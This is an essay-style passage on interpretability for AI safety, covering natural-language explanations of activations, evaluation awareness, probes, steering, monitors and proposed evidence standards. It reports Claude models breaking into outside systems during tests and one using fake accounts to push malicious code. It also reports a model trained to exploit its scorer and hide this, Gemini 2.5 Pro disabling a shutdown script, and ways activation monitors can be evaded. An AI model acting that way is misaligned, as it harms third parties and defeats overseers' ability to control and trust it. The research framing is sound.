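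The released versions do not seem to rely on such a code, since paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. But their explanations still include many false statements. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Such an error may even improve the reconstruction, because the name of a related chronicle brings the reconstructor close to the right subject. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction most, followed by false but related ones, then unrelated ones. These results were noisy averages, so they can't be used to verify an individual claim.

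More training did not make false claims less common. Claims were more likely to be true if they were about general themes rather than details, or if they recurred at several tokens. The researchers could test this only for claims about the text the model had read, so it is unknown whether the same patterns hold for claims about the model's intentions, which matter most to an auditor. The explanations may sound like thoughts partly because the initial training used Claude Opus 4.5's guesses about what a model would be thinking.

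Editing an explanation can test whether it describes something that affects behaviour. The researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet that normally ends in "rabbit". They changed the explanation's references to rabbits into references to mice, reconstructed activations from both versions, and steered the model along the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. Subject to the usual caution about steering, such a test supports the edited part of the explanation but provides little evidence about the other sentences.

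NLAs also helped agents investigate a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find the root cause of its behavior without access to the training data, while SAE latents did not reliably help. However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained information about the supposed flaws, and some of the information in its explanations might have come from those weights instead of the activation. That makes little difference for finding the cause, but it matters if the explanation is meant to show what the model was representing at that moment.

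Using an NLA as a monitor would take a lot of compute. It writes about 500 tokens to explain each activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to run on every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. Its best use is to generate hypotheses that an investigator can check in other ways.

### Newer models

Anthropic has continued to look for evaluation awareness inside its models. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, it reports that the model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this awareness has so far had only modest effects on behaviour.

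*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes and criticises a more elaborate measure that Anthropic reports for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readings connect the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice. The judge gave 6 or more to 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

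The post argues that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test awareness changes the model's behaviour. This is a serious omission, because a model that recognises a test in 43% of transcripts might behave almost identically without that knowledge, or much worse. The Sonnet 4.5 experiment had weaknesses, but it did produce an estimate of the difference.

### From explaining models to investigating them

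On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team had mainly aimed to build a full account of how neural networks work from interpretable components (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). It now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring for misalignment that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic research. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift to practical problems a year earlier, and in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 audit as an influence.

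One reason for Anthropic's shift is that reading what a model writes may become a less effective way to catch problems. Lindsey notes that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If more of the reasoning stays in the activations, monitors will have to examine the activations to find it.

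Another reason is that models have caused real incidents, and explaining these often depends on knowing what the model represented when it acted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A fifth case came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately allowed internet access. In nine of the 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one run, it used fake accounts to press a developer to approve malicious code.

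Sonnet 4.5 seems to have behaved better when it suspected a test, but evaluation awareness can also make a model behave worse. A model that mistakes a real network for a simulation may do harm because it thinks nothing is at stake. Investigators therefore need to know whether the model believed it was in a simulation, and its written reasoning may not reveal that.

Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 when tested again, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to better training or to the models recognizing that they were being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic tried to resolve the same ambiguity by steering Sonnet 4.5.

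### How much misalignment can this evidence rule out?

Internal evidence has been more useful for finding problems than for showing that none exist. Anthropic used the explanations to find faulty training data, and steering showed that a model's perfect test score depended partly on the model recognising that it was being tested. A search that finds nothing is harder to interpret, because the vectors might be the wrong ones, the explanations might omit the relevant fact, or the scenarios might not trigger the behaviour.

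Anthropic needs a negative conclusion of this kind to argue that its models are safe. One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is very unlikely. The report gives four arguments for this claim, including the alignment assessment, experience with earlier models and evidence about training. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

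Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the wider argument for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not independently test the models or the interpretability results.

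Anthropic had already raised its own rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how its models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. If METR is right that the risk is low mainly because the models' capabilities are limited, that reason will weaken as the models improve, and Anthropic will need much better evidence about their alignment to conclude that the risk is still low.

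## Why can one accuracy score not certify all three uses, and what would?

Even in a model with three units, a perfect accuracy score for detecting a concept is compatible with almost any result from an edit. Building better probes would therefore not tell us whether an edit will change the concept.

### A model with three units

Let c be 1 when a request asks for help with a cyberattack and 0 when it doesn't. The model computes three units from the request, a, b and d, and each of them equals c. It refuses when its output y is 1, where

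y = a or b

No part of the model takes d as input. A probe on any one of the three units classifies requests with 100% accuracy and an AUROC of 1.

Edits to the units have very different effects. On a harmless request, setting a to 1 makes the model refuse, while setting d to 1 does nothing. On an attack request, setting a to 0 also does nothing, because b is still 1. If we replace "or" with "and", the results for a are reversed:

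| Edit | "Or" model | "And" model |
|---|---|---|
| Set a to 1 on a harmless request | Now refuses | Still answers |
| Set a to 0 on an attack request | Still refuses | Now answers |
| Set d to 0 or 1 on any request | No change | No change |
| Set a and b to 1 on a harmless request | Now refuses | Now refuses |
| Set a and b to 0 on an attack request | Now answers | Now answers |

Without edits, the two models have the same units and give the same output on every request. Guo and colleagues proved that no statistic from unedited runs can distinguish such models, and these two are a small example.

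A probe that combines several units can steer the wrong way. Its score is w₁a + w₂b + w₃d, which here always equals (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)c, so any weights that add up to 1, such as −1, 0 and 2, make a perfect detector. Adding the direction (−1, 0, 2) to an attack request in the "and" model moves the units from (1, 1, 1) to (0, 1, 3). The probe's score rises from 1 to 6, but the model stops refusing.

The mean difference is (1, 1, 1). Adding it to a harmless request's activation gives exactly the activation of an attack request, so steering with it works in both models. But it changes every part of the activation that varies with c, whether or not refusal depends on that part. If some other behaviour depended on d, adding the mean difference would change that behaviour too.

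A monitor can fail for a different reason, which is that real requests may differ from those in the test set. Suppose a fourth unit, e, is 1 whenever a request contains the word "exploit". In the test set, every attack request contains the word and no harmless request does, so a probe on e is also 100% accurate. Among real users, perhaps 10% of attack requests and 2% of harmless ones contain it. The probe on e would then miss 90% of attacks, and its AUROC would be 0.54. A probe on d would still be perfect, even though d is useless for steering and removal. Because both probes are 100% accurate on the test set, that score can't be used to choose between them.

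*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) describes such gaps using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. The lowest rung covers associations in observed data, such as a probe's accuracy. The middle rung covers the average effects of interventions, and the top rung covers counterfactuals, or what would have happened on one particular input if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

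Joshi and colleagues put necessity on the top rung and point out that it depends on what the researcher holds fixed. In the "or" model, a is unnecessary if b stays as it is, but necessary if the researcher holds b at 0. Counterfactuals are easier to study in a neural network than in medicine because a researcher can rerun the same input with and without the edit, but the researcher still has to say what happened to b.

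### Evidence for steering

A developer who wants to steer a model needs to measure the vector's effect over a range of strengths, including the one they will use, on prompts not used to choose the vector, and in the setting where the model will run. Pinto's results show that a strength tuned in chat can be far too high for an agent. The developer should report the average effect along with the share of prompts on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

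Tests for side effects should cover general ability and also behaviours that the vector could plausibly disturb, such as refusals. A side effect could also be mistaken for success. In its advice on steering against evaluation awareness, Google DeepMind says a core difficulty is verifying that the behaviour changed because the model stopped recognising the test, rather than because the intervention disrupted something else. Random vectors with the same side effects on neutral text are a useful control, but they cannot rule out a more specific disturbance.

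The vector should also be tested against simpler methods. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) object that interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with other interpretability methods, which the paper calls "grading on a curve". They want comparisons with prompting and fine-tuning, which need no knowledge of the model's internals. Prompting beat every steering method in AxBench, so this comparison could change which method a developer chooses.

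This use doesn't require evidence that the model itself relies on the feature. In the "or" model, setting a to 1 produces refusals even if the developer doesn't know that b exists.

### Evidence for removal

Someone removing a behaviour does need to know about b, because deleting a alone changes nothing and a researcher could wrongly conclude that a is irrelevant. Lin and Liu (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* that an ablation may have no effect because the model spreads the information over several places.

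Testing every combination is rarely possible, since twenty suspect components make 190 pairs and over a million combinations in total. A method that needs fewer tests is to delete the component that seems most important, then repeat the search on the edited model. In the "or" model, b looks unimportant at first, but once a is deleted, deleting b stops the refusals. Repeating the search can reveal substitutes, but it won't find every one, because three components that can each do the job would all look unimportant at the start.

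The developer then has to try to bring the behaviour back. The attempts should match what an attacker could do:

- If users can only send text, the tests should include rephrased questions, other languages and prompts that someone has optimised to recover the behaviour.
- If the weights are public, the tests should also include changes to activations and further training, with some facts held out of the training so that the model cannot simply relearn them.

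Any report of a failed recovery should say how hard the testers tried.

Finally, the developer should measure what else the model lost, especially on closely related topics. A model that has lost its knowledge of hacking might also be worse at fixing security flaws, and a general exam could easily miss that. The tests should include written answers as well as multiple-choice questions.

### Evidence for monitoring

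For a monitor, the most useful number is the share of harmful cases it catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate. The developer should choose the threshold on one dataset and measure both rates on another, with enough harmless cases to estimate the false-positive rate reliably. The developer can then use these rates and the expected share of harmful cases in real use to estimate what fraction of alarms will be false.

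The new inputs should separate the concept from anything that accompanies it. For the probe on e, that means attack requests without the word "exploit" and harmless requests with it. For an agent, it means cases with the same situation but different actions. People who know about the monitor should also try to evade it. A text classifier is a natural comparison because it may do as well without access to activations.

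A monitor doesn't normally need evidence that the model uses the feature, since d has no influence on the output and is still a perfect detector. But such evidence matters if a developer trains the model in a way that penalises alarms, perhaps by accident. Training could then push d to zero, which would stop the alarms without changing the model's behaviour, because the model doesn't use d. In the "and" model, by contrast, pushing a to zero would also stop the refusals. Causal evidence can therefore help predict whether a monitor will keep working after such training, though the model could also learn to perform the same computation elsewhere.

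### What the proposed standards ask for

Barez and colleagues propose evaluating any interpretability method on five dimensions: whether its importance scores match the effects of real edits, how much of the behaviour it explains, whether the results are stable, whether they are causally valid, and whether people can use the explanations. For causal validity, they suggest scores based on how well the model performs the behaviour, M. For a set of components S,

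necessity = 1 − M(S ablated) / M(full model)

sufficiency = M(everything except S ablated) / M(full model)

If M is the share of attack requests the model refuses, a has a necessity of 0 and a sufficiency of 1 in the "or" model, and a necessity of 1 and a sufficiency of 0 in the "and" model. In both models, the pair a and b scores 1 on both measures, and d scores 0 on both. Necessity and sufficiency therefore show the differences that accuracy could not.

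Their score for side effects, called specificity, works less well. It divides the size of an edit's effect on the target behaviour by the sum of the sizes of its effects on all the behaviours tested, including the target. If an edit has an effect of 0.8 on the target and 0.1 on each of two other behaviours, its specificity is 0.8/1.0, or 0.80. If the researcher tests eight more behaviours and finds an effect of 0.1 on each, specificity falls to 0.8/1.8, or 0.44, although the edit has not changed. A researcher could therefore raise the score by testing fewer behaviours. The formula also averages each effect over prompts before taking its absolute value, so an edit that makes a behaviour much more common on half the prompts and much less common on the other half could count as having no effect.

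Barez and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are not the only ones, that thresholds for success may be arbitrary, and that testing everything would take a lot of resources. Their priorities for steering vectors include side effects and stability across strengths and paraphrases. For probes, they include performance on different distributions, necessity, and tests that intervene along the probe's direction. These causal tests are right for a claim that the model uses a concept, but d would fail them and still make a good monitor. The suggested metrics do not include a catch rate at a fixed false-positive rate, which an operator would need. The framework is most useful for circuits and removal, where necessity and sufficiency are central. Stability is also worth measuring, but it can't replace necessity and sufficiency because a stable result can still be wrong, as with Certified Circuits.

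Lin and Liu instead ask authors to state their assumptions. Authors should say in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, what kind of evidence supports it. They should then list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a possible disproof for each, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions were false. In the "or" model, someone who concludes that refusal does not depend on unit a because deleting it has no effect would have to state the assumption that no other unit does the same job, and a reviewer could then ask for evidence.

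To support their case, Lin and Liu audited ten papers. None had a section on such assumptions, and only two clearly separated the reported score from the conditions under which it would support a causal claim. They extended the audit to 30 papers and again reported finding no such section. But the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they couldn't tell what sections a paper contained. The two coders also often disagreed about how fully papers disclosed their assumptions.

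The audit also seems harsh on Wang and colleagues, whose circuit for finding the indirect object is one of the ten cases. Lin and Liu record the paper as containing no test that could count against its claims, but Wang and colleagues reported large failures in their own completeness tests. A paper can also be candid about its assumptions without having a section titled "Assumptions". Still, the broader complaint has other support. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence established. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

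Disclosing assumptions takes little effort and is useful whenever a developer relies on a causal claim, especially for removal. Disclosure doesn't make the assumptions true, and authors could fill the section with boilerplate, as Lin and Liu recognise.

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, focus on what happens after publication. They start with two peer-reviewed studies that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism. A third study found that both were partly right but had used methods that made them hard to compare. Replications, failed attempts and criticisms often end up in chat servers and social media threads, where they are easily lost. Lan and colleagues want a public platform to collect them, guidelines that the community revises as it learns, and a system that tracks which claims depend on which experiments. They compare this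 with standards in other fields, such as the minimum information that biologists report about microarray experiments.

They deliberately leave the specific guidelines to the community, and their examples are fairly general, such as following a probe with causal interventions and testing steering on diverse benchmarks. A developer therefore cannot yet use their proposal to decide whether a tool is ready. However, continuous review is especially valuable for removing knowledge. A claim that knowledge is gone can pass every test at publication and fail a year later when someone invents a better attack, and the model's users would need to know.

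These proposals are less independent than they may appear, because Fazl Barez co-wrote the survey, Orgad and colleagues' paper, and Lan and colleagues' paper.

### Results or mechanisms?

Google DeepMind's interpretability team prefers to judge tools by their results. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), it advises researchers to work on *proxy tasks*, which are measurable tasks on current models that stand in for goals nobody can test directly, such as controlling future models. The team judges a proxy by whether success on it would make a researcher more confident of progress towards the goal. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, including prompting, and developing complicated ones only if those fail.

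This advice comes partly from the team's experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active latents, but did not know what a given level of error meant for a practical use. Proxy tasks were much more informative. The team had predicted that probes built on a few latents would cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. Results on unlearning were also poor. The team then made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although it still considers them powerful for discovering things researchers did not know to look for.

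A proxy can become misleading when people optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception, just as the probe on e misses attackers who avoid one word. The team advises researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies could fail.

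Amer (2026), in *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, broadly supports the pragmatic approach but asks how anyone would know that a proxy had stopped tracking the goal. Amer calls the advice to attack one's own proxies "more of a practice norm than a solution". The objection is serious because e and c are identical in the test data, so that data cannot separate them. Checking real traffic at random is slow when harmful requests are rare. If 100 requests in a million were attacks, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about one. People who try to evade the monitor will find failures faster, but only the kinds they think of.

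Joshi and colleagues argue that this is a problem of causal evidence. Success on a proxy supports a wider conclusion only if the evidence rules out other internal explanations that would also succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They want researchers to say which explanations remain and what data would distinguish them. For example, if two properties always vary together, the data must include cases where one changes without the other. This is good advice, but a pragmatic researcher attacking the monitor would run much the same experiment. Although the theory explains why the experiment is necessary, researchers can't use it to identify "exploit" as the word to worry about.

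Looking inside the model might help. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks because people who know why a method works are more likely to get a warning before it fails. A researcher who traced e back to a single word, for example, would know at once how to evade the monitor. Gao cites as progress circuits with only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels, for behaviours roughly as complex as finding the indirect object. However, these circuits came from models that Gao's team had trained to be easier to interpret, and Gao concedes that every current method scores zero on the strongest tests anyone has devised. For now, a developer couldn't require a tool to meet the standard of full understanding.

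*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind, argues that measuring interventions tends to crowd out understanding, so a field cannot easily pursue both. This may be a fair concern about how researchers spend their time, but it doesn't show that results are the wrong test for a tool someone wants to use today.

A more practical criticism is that "results" can be vague. In *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory*, Hullman argues that pragmatic research won't settle what works until researchers formalise what they mean by a concrete task. For a monitor, this could mean listing the possible actions, such as allowing, reviewing or blocking a request, and assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake, as Erramilli did in ObserverBench.

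With that addition, the pragmatic standard works well for steering and monitoring, because a developer can measure the outcome that matters under conditions close to real use. It is much weaker for removing a behaviour from a model with public weights, because the goal is that nobody will ever recover the behaviour, and a proxy task can test only some of the ways people might try. Evidence about backup routes is then essential, though even that can't prove that recovery is impossible.

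Google DeepMind mostly avoids goals of this kind. In a companion post, the team members write that interpretability is good for qualitative insights but weak on completeness and precision, so they choose problems that don't require high-confidence explanations. They would rather gather evidence about whether a model was scheming in one incident than try to prove that the model is aligned.

Explaining an incident is still a causal question. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. They changed the prompt to give shutdown priority over everything else, and the model then complied every time. This intervention tested a prediction, as Joshi and colleagues recommend, and needed no access to activations.

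Joshi and colleagues also accept that different uses need different amounts of causal evidence. They suggest that a classifier needs only a representation that keeps the classes separable, steering needs one that isolates the group of dimensions carrying a concept, and editing knowledge needs one that identifies individual variables. They leave open how much evidence is enough in practice.
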